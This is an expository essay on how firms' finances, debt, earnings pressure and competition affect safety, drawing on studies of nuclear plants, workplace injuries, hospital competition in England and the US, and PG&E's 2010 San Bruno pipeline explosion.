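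INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry and worded them so tactfully that the criticism was hard to find. It then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, which allowed more candour but left the public unaware of the findings.

INPO cannot close a plant, but it can put heavy pressure on the plant's managers. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, INPO found that managers were not enforcing proper standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. A stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive achieved little. INPO then assembled a panel from other companies. The panel's harsh criticism led the board to push the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the necessary changes, and safety and reliability improved.

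Competitors cooperate in this way because a serious accident at one plant threatens them all. One utility's chief executive said, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Electricity can come from other sources, so the public can decide to do without nuclear power. Germany, Switzerland and Italy announced plans to do so after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which governments regard as too important to close, so banks have less reason to restrain one another.

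The Price-Anderson Act also links reactor owners financially, because they must all contribute to a common fund if an accident at any plant causes more harm than that plant's insurance covers. Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, puts the total limit on liability at $12 billion, or about $115 million for each of the 104 reactors then operating. An owner contributes the same amount whether the accident happens at its own plant or a rival's. This gives owners a reason to care about their rivals' standards, but it also spreads the cost of one owner's carelessness across the industry.

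INPO and the fund covered sold and unsold reactors alike, so they cannot explain a difference between the two groups. But they may explain why new owners did not lower their standards under pressure to produce. The comparison cannot show what would have happened if owners had faced market prices without these safeguards.

### Minor events and meltdowns

Hausman acknowledges that the most important risk, a catastrophe, cannot be measured directly. The study assumes that reactors with fewer minor events are also less likely to have a disaster. That assumption is more plausible for some disasters than others. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl began inside the plants, and human error made them worse. Better maintenance and training could prevent such accidents as well as ordinary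 shutdowns. The Fukushima disaster began with an earthquake and a tsunami. A higher sea wall might have prevented it, but a sea wall doesn't help keep a reactor running in a normal year, so an owner trying to avoid shutdowns has little reason to build one.

Deregulation might also create hazards outside the plant. In 1999 the Commission's staff warned that deregulation could make the electricity grid less reliable and lengthen the time needed to restore power to a reactor after a blackout. They expected the added risk to be small, but reactors need power to cool their fuel, and losing it caused the meltdowns at Fukushima. This risk would not show up in a record of fires and enforcement actions.

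The absence of a meltdown at the sold reactors is also weak evidence that the sales didn't make meltdowns more likely. By the end of 2009, the reactors had operated for roughly 350 reactor-years under their new owners. If the risk had been one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years and the sales had tripled it, there would still have been about a 90% chance of no meltdown in that time.

Market incentives are also weakest for the worst accidents, because owners do not pay for all of the harm. Davis notes that an accident like Fukushima could easily cause more damage than the $12 billion limit on liability in the United States. Ramseyer, in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, argues that limited liability had the same effect in Japan. Large earthquakes and tsunamis strike the coast near Fukushima every century, so the danger was foreseeable, but Tokyo Electric knew it would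 never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown.

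## Workplace injuries when firms gain or lose cash

Serious accidents at airlines and reactors are rare, and most studies of them cannot fully separate the effects of a firm's finances from those of its management quality. Workplace injuries are far more common. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026) reports 2.5 million nonfatal injuries in US workplaces in 2024, the fewest since 2003. Firms also sometimes gain or lose cash for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. Injuries fell at firms that gained cash this way, especially those with heavy debts, and rose at firms that lost it. But profitable firms also have more injuries when they are straining to meet an earnings target, and a boom can make a firm richer and its work more dangerous.

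### Debt and cash flow

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from individual workplaces, such as factories, warehouses and shops, to the accounts of the companies that owned them. The data cover 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. The average workplace had 353 employees and about four injuries a year per 100 workers.

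Companies with more debt had more injuries. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. These estimates compare each workplace with its own average and allow for changes in its industry and state. Injuries did not predict a company's debt in later years, so they are unlikely to have driven companies into debt. But a company might borrow to expand, and new and overworked staff would have more injuries whether or not money was tight.

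Companies with larger cash reserves and higher cash flow also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with its own average. Well-run companies may simply have both more cash and fewer injuries. In Rose's airline data, the same kind of adjustment strengthened the link between profits and safety.

### Three cash shocks

The ideal experiment would give a random sum of money to one of two identical firms and then compare their injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that came close to this.

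In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits once at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. Companies without foreign profits gained nothing. Then, from August 2007, credit became scarce, and companies with a lot of debt falling due had trouble replacing it. They had set most of the repayment dates years earlier, without knowing a crisis was coming. The third event was the rise in the price of oil from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, and then its fall to the $40s. This changed how much cash oil producers could pass to their other businesses, so Cohn and Wardlaw studied injuries at the producers' workplaces outside oil extraction.

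In each case they paired the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. To make the results comparable, the last column of the table shows the estimated effect of extra cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets (one standard deviation).

| Event | Change in injury rate at affected workplaces | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow |
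|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | about 2% lower | 8.7% lower |
| Credit crisis | about 3% higher | 11.9% lower |
| Oil price | about 2% lower when the price doubled | 8.4% lower |

For a company with $1 billion in assets, one standard deviation is $146 million a year, far more than most of these companies gained or lost, so the middle column is a better guide to what happened than the scaled figures. The scaled figures also depend on rough guesses about the size of each shock, such as the assumption that no company could renew any debt in 2008.

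None of the three tests is convincing alone. In the credit crisis test, the affected workplaces were in different industries from the comparison workplaces, and their injury rates were already on a different trend. The oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies, and oil prices could have influenced some of them directly. The tax holiday provides the best comparison, but when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, only one of their two statistical models still gave a significant result. However, the three events mostly affected different companies, so a single hidden difference between companies is unlikely to explain all three results. Together, the tests are fairly good evidence that cash itself affects safety.

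The tax holiday and high oil prices reduced injuries more at companies with more debt, which fits the theory that extra cash matters most to firms that are short of it. Similarly, *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse when firms broke the terms of their loans and lenders, who gain more control after a breach, pressed them to cut costs.

### When extra money comes from extra demand

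Firms usually get richer because customers want more of what they sell, which also makes slowing down for safety more expensive. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects using data on US metal mines from 1983 to 2015. World markets set metal prices, which no single US mine can influence.

In their model, a mine chooses its output *q* and its safety equipment *E* to maximise

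*p* × *q* − *κ* × *A* − *R* × *E*.

Here *p* is the price of the metal, *A* is the number of accidents, *κ* is what each accident costs the mine, and *R* is the cost of obtaining a unit of equipment, including the cost of finance. Accidents rise with output and fall with equipment and training, but training takes time from production. A higher metal price makes the mine produce more and train less, which causes accidents. It also improves the mine's credit, which lowers *R* and helps the mine buy equipment that prevents accidents. Cash from other sources lowers *R* without making production more valuable, so it should only reduce accidents.

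The temptation to produce more was stronger. When the price of a mine's own metal rose 1%, its injury rate rose 0.15% in the next quarter, and inspectors found 0.13% more safety violations. A 20% price rise would therefore mean about 3% more injuries per worker. Serious injuries also increased, so the result is not due only to workers reporting more minor ones.

To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues looked at mines whose owner also mined a different metal. If the price of silver rises, the owner of a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend at both, but gold is no more profitable to dig. A 1% rise in the prices of the metals from an owner's other mines lowered a mine's injury rate by 0.021%. The prices of randomly chosen metals that the owner did not mine had no effect. The estimate is small partly because an owner may pass on only some of the extra cash to the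 mine, so it doesn't show how much a given sum would reduce injuries.

A rise in a mine's own metal price also increased injuries about twice as much at mines with sister mines as at mines without them, although the difference is just short of significant at the 5% level. Mines with sister mines are probably less short of cash, so a price rise does less to ease their finances, but it gives them the same reason to hurry. The same haste may help explain why the airline industry as a whole was no safer after profitable years.

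### Pressure to meet a forecast

A firm can be under financial pressure without being short of cash. Stock-market analysts forecast listed companies' earnings, and when a company narrowly misses a forecast, its share price can fall sharply. eBay's shares fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below the forecast. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether managers' efforts to avoid such misses make work less safe for employees.

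A study of 868 firms from 2002 to 2011 compared those that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share with those that missed it or beat it by more. Injury rates were roughly 12% higher at the firms that just met or beat the forecast, according to the researchers' own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* (UCLA Anderson Review) puts the typical injury rate at one worker in 24 for these firms and one in 27 for the rest.

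Heavier workloads and cuts to safety spending may explain the extra injuries. At firms that had only just met the forecast, injuries were higher when each employee produced more, which suggests faster work or longer hours. Injuries were also higher when these firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Companies don't publish their safety spending, so discretionary spending is a crude measure of it.

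These are correlations, and firms that only just meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways the study could not measure. Firms that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have the higher injury rate, as we would expect them to if a rush of orders were raising both output per worker and injuries. The result resembles Madsen's finding that airlines have the most accidents when their profits are close to target.

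Many firms in this position are profitable. Suppose analysts expect a company with 500 million shares to earn $2.00 a share, and it is on course for $1.98. Its profit will be $990 million, which is $10 million short of the forecast, and postponing some training and maintenance might close the gap. Tight budgets can do similar damage inside rich companies even when no forecast is involved. In 2005 an explosion at the Texas City refinery of BP, then one of the most profitable companies in the world, killed 15 workers and injured 180. Investigators found that pressure to cut costs had led managers to remove the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years.

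### After private-equity buyouts

In a private-equity buyout, investors buy a whole company, largely with borrowed money. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. After the buyouts, injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces in the same industry. The fall began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. This suggests that extra debt does not always make workplaces more dangerous.

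Government inspectors on surprise visits also became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation, so the companies were not just reporting fewer injuries. The new owners cut staff by about 13%, but the cuts were deeper at the safer workplaces, so they had not simply got rid of dangerous jobs.

Debt may still have done some harm. Injuries fell less after buyouts that left the company with more debt, though this estimate is imprecise. Other changes evidently outweighed any harm from debt. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected far more information about daily operations. The buyouts also freed companies from quarterly forecasts. One former private-equity executive said owners sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years while they invested, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment."

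Some of the data support this explanation. Injuries fell more at companies that had been followed by many analysts, had investors who traded often, or had accounts that showed signs of managers making earnings look better. Buyouts of already private companies, which had no such forecasts to meet, brought no detectable change in injuries, but that sample was small. Private-equity firms may also pick companies whose operations they know how to improve. And they plan to sell the companies later, so a clean safety record is worth money to them.

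Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and more discussion of safety on their earnings calls. Regular questions from analysts about injuries could make a firm safer on average, even if its managers neglect safety to meet analysts' forecasts in a bad quarter.

### Conflicting evidence on competition

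Recent studies that test competition, rather than cash or debt, disagree about whether it makes workplaces safer.

*Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 8,000 US firms from 2000 to 2018. It measures competitive threat by how closely a firm's description of its products matched the changes in its rivals' descriptions. In a given year, 17% of firms in the least threatened third of the sample broke a regulation, compared with 7.4% in the most threatened third. Firms under more threat also had fewer injuries and higher estimated safety spending. When large cuts in import tariffs exposed firms to foreign rivals, their penalties for violations of all kinds fell by about 19% relative to those of other firms. Chen and colleagues argue that competition gives customers and workers alternatives, which makes it easier for them to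 leave a misbehaving firm.

*The impact of product market competition on workplace safety* (Islam, Loriot and Rahman, 2025) also used tariff cuts and concluded that competition increases workplace safety violations and the penalties for them. Pressure from analysts worsened this effect, and unions reduced it. A 2023 study summarised by Temple University (2025) found that Chinese imports raised injury rates at US manufacturers and reduced their safety investment. The harm was smaller in more concentrated markets.

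The studies conflict partly because they count different things. A manufacturer that responds to imports by moving production abroad will commit fewer violations in the United States, even if its remaining factories are no safer. Injury rates avoid this problem because they account for the number of workers. That is a reason to give the import study more weight, but Chen and colleagues also found lower injury rates at firms under more threat, so the direction of the effect remains unsettled.

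### Who pays for an injury

Worker injuries are expensive for employers because workers in dangerous jobs demand higher pay, insurance premiums rise, and production stops during investigations. Cohn and Wardlaw used the link between injuries and companies' market value to estimate that each injury costs the firm about $99,000. They also cite an estimate that US workplace injuries and illnesses cost society $250 billion a year, or about $71,000 for each of roughly 3.5 million cases. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that employers bear much of the cost of injuries. An airline's owners, by contrast, bear only a small part of the harm from a fatal crash.

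How a firm responds to pressure seems to depend on what share of the cost of harm it pays. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more. Pollution mostly harms people who are neither workers nor customers, and a 2022 study described by UCLA Anderson Review found that US firms released 15% more toxins when under pressure to meet an earnings forecast.

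Extra cash may do less to protect outsiders than to protect workers. Suppose a machine guard costs $60,000 and prevents one injury that would cost the firm $99,000. A firm short of money might delay buying the guard, and a windfall would let it go ahead with the purchase. A filter at the same price might prevent $99,000 of harm to the neighbours, but the firm would have to pay for only $10,000 of that harm. Managers who cared only about profit would not buy the filter however much cash they had.

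## Hospital competition, mergers and patient deaths

Evidence from import tariffs and workplace injuries is mixed on whether competition makes firms safer. Hospitals are a better test because patients seldom travel far for care, so a single country has many local markets, from towns with one hospital to cities with more than twenty. Governments have also changed how hospitals compete without changing the medicine they practise. In England, competition was associated with more heart-attack deaths in the 1990s, when hospitals bargained over prices and nobody published their death rates, but with fewer after 2006, when the government fixed prices and patients could compare hospitals. Both effects are modest, and researchers still dispute the second.

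### Why researchers count heart-attack deaths

Most of these studies measure quality by the share of heart-attack patients who die within about 30 days of reaching hospital. Fast, competent treatment saves many of these patients, and deaths are common enough to compare across hospitals. In England in 2008, 11.7% of emergency heart-attack patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.2% of patients who had a planned hip replacement. Ambulances usually take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so the sickest patients don't raise a good hospital's death rate by choosing to go there. Researchers also adjust the death rates for patients' age, sex and other illnesses.

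Competition is harder to measure. Mordoh (2011), in a review for the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, noted that most studies rely on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and do not examine how hospitals respond to rivals. The index can mislead if researchers calculate it from patients' actual choices of hospital. An excellent hospital that attracted every patient in its area would look like a monopoly, making it appear that monopoly improves quality. Careful studies therefore use distance and other factors unrelated to quality to predict where patients would go, and calculate the index from those predictions.

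### Competing on quality or on price

A hospital gains financially from better care only if the improvement attracts patients and the hospital is paid more for each one than the treatment costs. Suppose the government pays £3,000 for an operation that costs the hospital £2,500, and better nursing would cost £100,000 a year. A hospital with no rivals nearby might attract 50 more patients a year and earn £25,000 from them, which would not cover the nursing. A hospital with several rivals might attract 300 and earn £150,000, leaving £50,000 after paying for the nursing. But if the operation costs £3,200, the hospital loses £200 on every extra patient. The hospital with rivals then has a stronger financial reason to let quality fall, because more of its patients would leave.

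When hospitals can also choose their prices, competition can raise or lower quality. In a model by the economists David Dranove and Mark Satterthwaite, it lowers quality if it makes buyers more sensitive to price alone, and raises quality if it mainly makes them more sensitive to quality. Buyers always know the price but may know little about a hospital's death rate, so a hospital that spends money on saving lives may win no extra contracts, while a rival can win them by cutting its price. Spence's analysis of monopoly likewise does not predict that competition always improves quality.

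### The English market of the 1990s

In 1991 the British government split the National Health Service (NHS), which provides free care paid for by taxes, into buyers and sellers. Local health authorities and some family doctors received budgets to buy hospital care, and public hospitals competed for their contracts. The buyers cared about price because their budgets were tight, but they had little information about quality. Patients could not easily change buyer.

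*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000; journal version 2004) examined heart-attack deaths at about 200 hospitals between 1995 and 1998. It measured competition by the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive, relative to the population. Hospitals with more competition had higher death rates. The average rate was 19%, and moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised it by 0.9 percentage points. That is about three more deaths a year at a hospital with the sample average of 319 heart-attack admissions.

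This study compares hospitals at one time, so lasting differences between them could explain its results. The hospitals facing the most competition were in inner cities, where people are poorer and sicker. Propper and colleagues controlled for patients' age and sex and for local unemployment, but they had no data on individual patients and called the results preliminary. Burgess, Gossage and Propper (2008) then used changes in competition over time as well as differences between places, and again found that more competition was associated with worse survival.

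The likely reason is that hospitals moved effort towards results that buyers could see, such as waiting times. Hospitals under competitive pressure may have shortened waits by giving less attention to emergency care. The government did not publish hospital death rates until 1999, after the market had ended. Propper and colleagues suggested that this delay may have been a mistake, since the market was meant to rely on such information.

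### Fixed prices and patient choice after 2006

From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of at least four or five hospitals. The government set a price for each type of treatment, so hospitals could not compete on price. Patients and doctors could compare waiting times when booking, and from 2007 they could also check infection and death rates on a public website. Public hospitals had no shareholders, but they had good reason to attract patients. Managers who ran up losses could lose their jobs, while successful hospitals gained more independence and could keep their surpluses.

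The reform applied everywhere, so there was no untouched group of hospitals for comparison. But choice meant little to patients with only one hospital nearby, so researchers could compare areas where the reform had a strong effect on competition with areas where it had a weak one. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, followed about 430,000 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. Death rates were falling nationally as treatment improved. They fell at about the same pace in competitive and uncompetitive areas before the reform, and faster in competitive areas afterwards.

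The estimated coefficient was 0.0014 per quarter for each unit of competition, measured as the logarithm of the number of equal-sized hospitals that would give the same concentration. For a market with four equal hospitals instead of two, the extra fall in the death rate each year is

0.0014 × 4 × (ln 4 − ln 2) = 0.0039,

or 0.39 percentage points. The average death rate over the period was 13.8%. Cooper and colleagues estimated that the reform prevented about 300 deaths a year.

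They also checked whether they had only detected faster improvement in cities. Competition between local secondary schools, which is also strongest in cities, did not predict any change in heart-attack deaths. When they replaced hospital competition with an indicator for urban areas, the estimate was half as large and not statistically significant. However, when they estimated each year separately, only the change in 2007 was significant. Under three of their seven alternative measures of competition, competitive areas were already improving slightly more slowly than other areas before 2006, so some of these areas' later gains could have been catching up.

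*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007 and reached a similar conclusion. After the reform, a market 10% less concentrated had a heart-attack death rate about 2.5% lower (a third of a percentage point) and about 0.7% fewer deaths from all causes. Patients in competitive markets had shorter stays, but earlier discharge did not explain the lower death rate, because the result held when deaths outside hospital were included. Spending per patient did not rise. The same analysis for 2001 to 2003, before the reform, found no effect.

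Without the controls for patients, the estimated effect on heart-attack deaths in hospital is less than half as large and no longer statistically significant, although the effect on deaths from all causes remains. The overall benefit was small at first because markets became only slightly less concentrated between 2003 and 2007. Gaynor and colleagues credited that change with a 0.2% fall in hospital deaths. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the paper's published version put the benefit at $479 million a year and found that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least.

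### The dispute over the English results

The prime minister, David Cameron, used the research by Cooper and colleagues to defend a bill that would extend competition in the NHS. Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) replied in *The Lancet* with *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*, which argued that the research did not establish cause and effect. Their central objection, as reported in Queen Mary, University of London's *Government claim that patient choice improves healthcare is based on flawed research*, was that nobody had explained why choosing a hospital for a hernia or knee operation should help people having heart attacks, who do not choose their hospital.

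The proposed explanation is better management. In a 2015 study, Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper and colleagues interviewed managers and senior staff at English hospitals about management practices and found that hospitals with more competition were better managed. A management score one standard deviation higher was associated with a heart-attack death rate 0.66 percentage points lower. If competition for knee patients leads a hospital to organise its wards and promote its nurses more sensibly, heart-attack patients may benefit too. This fits the quiet-life argument that managers without rivals avoid difficult changes.

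Good management could itself affect how many hospitals survive in an area, so Bloom and colleagues looked for a cause of competition unrelated to management, and chose electoral politics. Closing a hospital is unpopular, and governments avoid it where a few votes could decide a parliamentary seat. Areas with many closely fought seats therefore kept more hospitals, and these hospitals were better managed. This supports the view that competition improves management, as long as closely fought seats did not help hospitals in other ways. Bloom, Cooper and colleagues argued in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)* that political favour brought hospitals little extra money, since most funds went to local purchasing bodies.

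Pollock and colleagues also suggested that angioplasty, a new treatment for blocked arteries, could explain the fall in deaths. The response pointed out that both studies had tested this, and that allowing for differences in heart treatment made Gaynor and colleagues' estimate larger. The critics also doubted that patients were choosing hospitals, since only about half knew they could. But hospitals may respond to the threat of losing even a minority of patients, and after the reform, hospitals with low death rates did gain more patients than those with high ones.

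*Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) posed a more serious challenge, using new data. It followed patients aged 35 to 74 until 2010, distinguished between types of heart attack, which differ in how deadly they are, and allowed the effects of age and illness on survival to change over time. With these improvements, it found that the reform had no statistically significant effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.22. If the reform had done nothing, three independent tests would still have about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result.

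The estimates for heart attacks and strokes also pointed towards fewer deaths, so the study does not suggest that choice was harmful in emergencies. But it does make the claim of 300 lives saved a year doubtful. A commentary published by the Health Foundation, a British charity, concluded that competition had at best a marginal benefit, too small to justify a phrase like "death by market power". That seems a fair reading of the evidence on emergency care.

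The results for planned operations are less reassuring. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after the reform, public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements and had longer waiting times. They think hospitals lost money on these operations because the fixed prices were too low. But Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, found that the reform saved lives among heart bypass patients.

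### US hospitals and mergers

The best-known American study, by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (2000), covers heart-attack patients from 1985 to 1994 who were insured by Medicare, the government programme for older people. Medicare sets its own prices, so hospitals compete for its patients on quality. In the 1980s competition improved survival but also raised costs, so it had no clear overall benefit. In the 1990s it reduced both costs and deaths. In one version of the analysis, being treated in the least concentrated quarter of markets rather than the most concentrated lowered a patient's chance of dying within a year by 3.37 percentage points.

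Other American studies found different results. Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town found that in the Los Angeles area, more competition for Medicare patients was associated with more deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia. They suggested this was because Medicare paid Californian hospitals too little for heart-attack patients, the same explanation as for English hip replacements. Dana Mukamel and colleagues found no link between concentration and Medicare patients' deaths from all causes.

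Mergers might offer a cleaner test, since they can remove a competitor immediately. An early study by Barton Hamilton and Vivian Ho found that mergers had no effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes. In 2020 Nancy Beaulieu and colleagues compared 246 US hospitals bought by other hospitals or hospital systems with almost 2,000 that had not changed owners. Patients' ratings of their care fell modestly after the purchases, roughly equivalent to a drop from the 50th to the 41st percentile. Death rates within 30 days did not change detectably, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of more than about 0.14 percentage points.

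Not every merger increases market power. The buyer may come from another region, and it may bring money or expertise. This may be why a 2021 study by Joanna Jiang and colleagues found that heart-attack deaths fell more at rural hospitals that merged than at similar ones that stayed independent. Mergers also take years to change how a hospital works. The merger evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that deaths rise soon after a hospital loses a competitor, but it also doesn't show that a hospital with a secure market position uses it to make patients safer.

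### Money and market power compared

In England after 2006, a hospital without rivals could not raise its prices, so market power gave it security but no extra revenue. In the United States, market power often brings both. Prices for privately insured patients are about 15% higher in areas with one hospital than in areas with at least four, according to the American Economic Association. Comparing the two countries' results cannot separate the effects of money from those of security, but studying changes in what governments pay hospitals can help.

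In a 2003 study of US heart-attack patients, Yu-Chu Shen found that cuts in Medicare payments led to more deaths soon after admission, though not to lower survival beyond a year. Cooper and colleagues report that the harm was greatest in competitive markets. A hospital with market power may be able to offset a payment cut by charging private insurers more, whereas one with several rivals has to reduce its costs. If so, market power would protect patients from a financial shock even if it made hospitals less careful in normal times.

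A payment cut also reduces a hospital's incentive to attract patients. In the earlier example, a hospital that receives £2,600 instead of £3,000 for each operation has less money and earns only £100 instead of £500 from each extra patient. Both changes discourage spending on quality, and the second matters most where quality attracts the most patients. Shen's result could therefore reflect weaker incentives as much as a shortage of money.

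The English reform also changed hospitals' finances. It based the price of each treatment on the average cost across all hospitals, so hospitals with low costs gained money and those with high costs lost it. If the gains had gone mainly to hospitals in competitive areas, the extra money could have explained their lower death rates. Gaynor and colleagues tested this by adding each hospital's surplus or deficit to their analysis, and the effect of competition barely changed. The test is imperfect because a good hospital may attract more patients and earn a surplus as a result. Still, it suggests that the benefit of competition to patients in England did not depend on making hospitals richer.

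### When buyers can see quality

The contrast between the two English markets suggests that competition helps when buyers can see quality and prices are fixed, and can do harm when quality is hidden and hospitals compete on price. But the government changed both conditions at about the same time and also greatly increased NHS spending, so the contrast alone cannot show which condition mattered more.

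Moscelli and colleagues (2018) summarise several American studies of hospital competition. One found that when hospitals' results for heart bypass surgery became public, deaths among the sickest patients fell in the more competitive areas. That is what one would expect if competition improves quality only once buyers can observe it. Another found that competition reduced heart-attack deaths but worsened care for patients with dementia, who may be less able to judge their treatment or move elsewhere.

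Price competition does not always harm patients. The Los Angeles study that found more deaths among Medicare patients also found fewer among members of health maintenance organisations, private insurance plans that bargain with hospitals over prices. These plans buy care for many people and may be better informed than the English health authorities were. The English hip and knee results show that fixing prices is not enough if they are set too low. For competition to help patients, a reward for attracting them and some way of recognising good care both seem necessary.

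Buyers do not need to be experts. Few patients have the same operation twice, so most cannot punish a bad hospital by refusing to return. But family doctors send patients to the same hospitals year after year and hear how those patients fared, which gives hospitals a reputation to protect. Cooper and colleagues cite Klein and Leffler's theory for this reason. The mechanism works because the people at risk are the hospital's customers or have a doctor choosing for them. It would not protect outsiders, such as a chemical plant's neighbours, who are not customers and cannot take their business elsewhere.

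## PG&E and Boeing: secure market positions and safety failures

Unlike statistical studies of hospitals or airlines, official inquiries into a single disaster can sometimes show what managers knew when they cut a precaution, because investigators read internal emails and budgets. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, and the aircraft maker Boeing both had customers who could hardly go elsewhere and serious accidents that investigators considered preventable.

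PG&E has a legal monopoly over the gas and electricity networks in much of northern and central California, but the state sets its prices and the return it is meant to earn. PG&E is therefore secure but not unusually profitable. Boeing shares the market for large airliners with one rival, Airbus. It sets its own prices and had an operating margin of about 12% in 2018, but it can lose orders.

### How PG&E's customers pay for safety

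The California Public Utilities Commission sets PG&E's prices every few years, using a forecast of what the company will need:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (*r* × *B*)

*B* is the value of PG&E's pipes, wires and other assets, and *r* is the return investors may earn on them. Inspections and most repairs count as operating costs, so customers pay for them but investors earn no return on them.

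PG&E can spend less than the forecast. Suppose the forecast includes $100 million a year for inspections and repairs, and PG&E spends only $90 million. Unless the Commission has set special rules, PG&E keeps the other $10 million a year as pre-tax profit until the next review. This rewards efficiency, and customers benefit later if the next forecast is lower. But PG&E gains the same $10 million if it skips inspections, and a regulator who sees only the totals cannot tell which happened. The Commission can remove the incentive to skip inspections with a one-way balancing account, which returns unspent money to customers.

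A monopoly can therefore face strong pressure to cut costs even without competitors. Its customers cannot leave when safety gets worse, so the regulator has to notice the cuts.

### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010 a 30-inch gas pipeline burst under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), PG&E had installed the pipe in 1956 with a faulty weld that was visible at the time. The flaw grew over the decades, and the pipe burst when badly planned electrical work at a gas terminal raised the pressure. PG&E then took 95 minutes to stop the gas, partly because the line had no automatic or remotely controlled valves.

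A mistake made in 1956 is weak evidence about modern finances, but PG&E had 54 years to find it. The NTSB blamed the company's inspection programme for missing the flaw, and federal and state regulators for exempting old pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have revealed it. Some of the same failings had contributed to PG&E gas accidents in 1981 and 2008. The NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, said PG&E had "exploited weaknesses in a lax system of oversight" and that regulators had placed "a blind trust" in the companies they supervised, ISHN reported.

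PG&E's lawyer argued that once the pipe was in the ground, no reasonable operator would have prevented the explosion. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), an office that represents customers before the Commission, replied that by PG&E's own admission, a device travelling inside the pipe would have found the defects. PG&E had often chosen a cheaper method that looks for corrosion on the outside. It had also dropped a plan to replace 15 miles of pipe a year, and its new programme replaced 25 miles in 11 years, about 15% of the earlier pace. The Division was arguing one side of a legal case, but a PG&E witness conceded its point that state inspectors auditing the programme examined documents and did not dig up pipes.

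### Did PG&E spend what it collected?

The Commission said in 2011 that PG&E had spent $183 million less than authorised on pipelines between 1987 and 1999. The Commission did not know exactly where that money had gone, according to International Business Times' *PG&E $183 million of unspent funds approved for pipeline fixes*. Its safety staff calculated that PG&E had underspent by $156 million from 1997 to 2010 on gas transmission, the large pipelines like the one at San Bruno. They also calculated that this business had earned over $400 million more than its authorised return.

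Overland Consulting, which audited PG&E for the Commission, later found that PG&E had left another $50 million unspent on the smaller pipes that serve homes. Claims Journal (2013) reported that the auditors could not say exactly how PG&E had used the money, but they blamed ineffective executives. PG&E disputed some of these findings and said it had recently spent more on improvements than customers had paid for, according to KPBS (2013).

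An expert from the consultancy Brattle, testifying for PG&E, reached the opposite conclusion about gas transmission. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* covers 12 years and finds that spending equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts.

Experts can disagree about this because the authorised amount is often an estimate. Suppose PG&E asks for $500 million, including $60 million for pipe repairs, and settles for a total of $450 million without agreeing what to cut. If the repair budget is cut by the same 10% as the total, the authorised amount for repairs is $54 million; if it is spared, the amount is still $60 million. If PG&E spends $57 million on repairs, it has overspent by $3 million on the first estimate and underspent by $3 million on the second.

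The earnings are more informative than the disputed shortfall. If the staff's figures are right, the extra $400 million would have covered the missing $156 million more than twice over. California's electricity crisis left PG&E bankrupt from 2001 to 2004, but the Division's most detailed criticisms concern budget cuts from 2008 to 2010, when the company was earning more than $1 billion a year.

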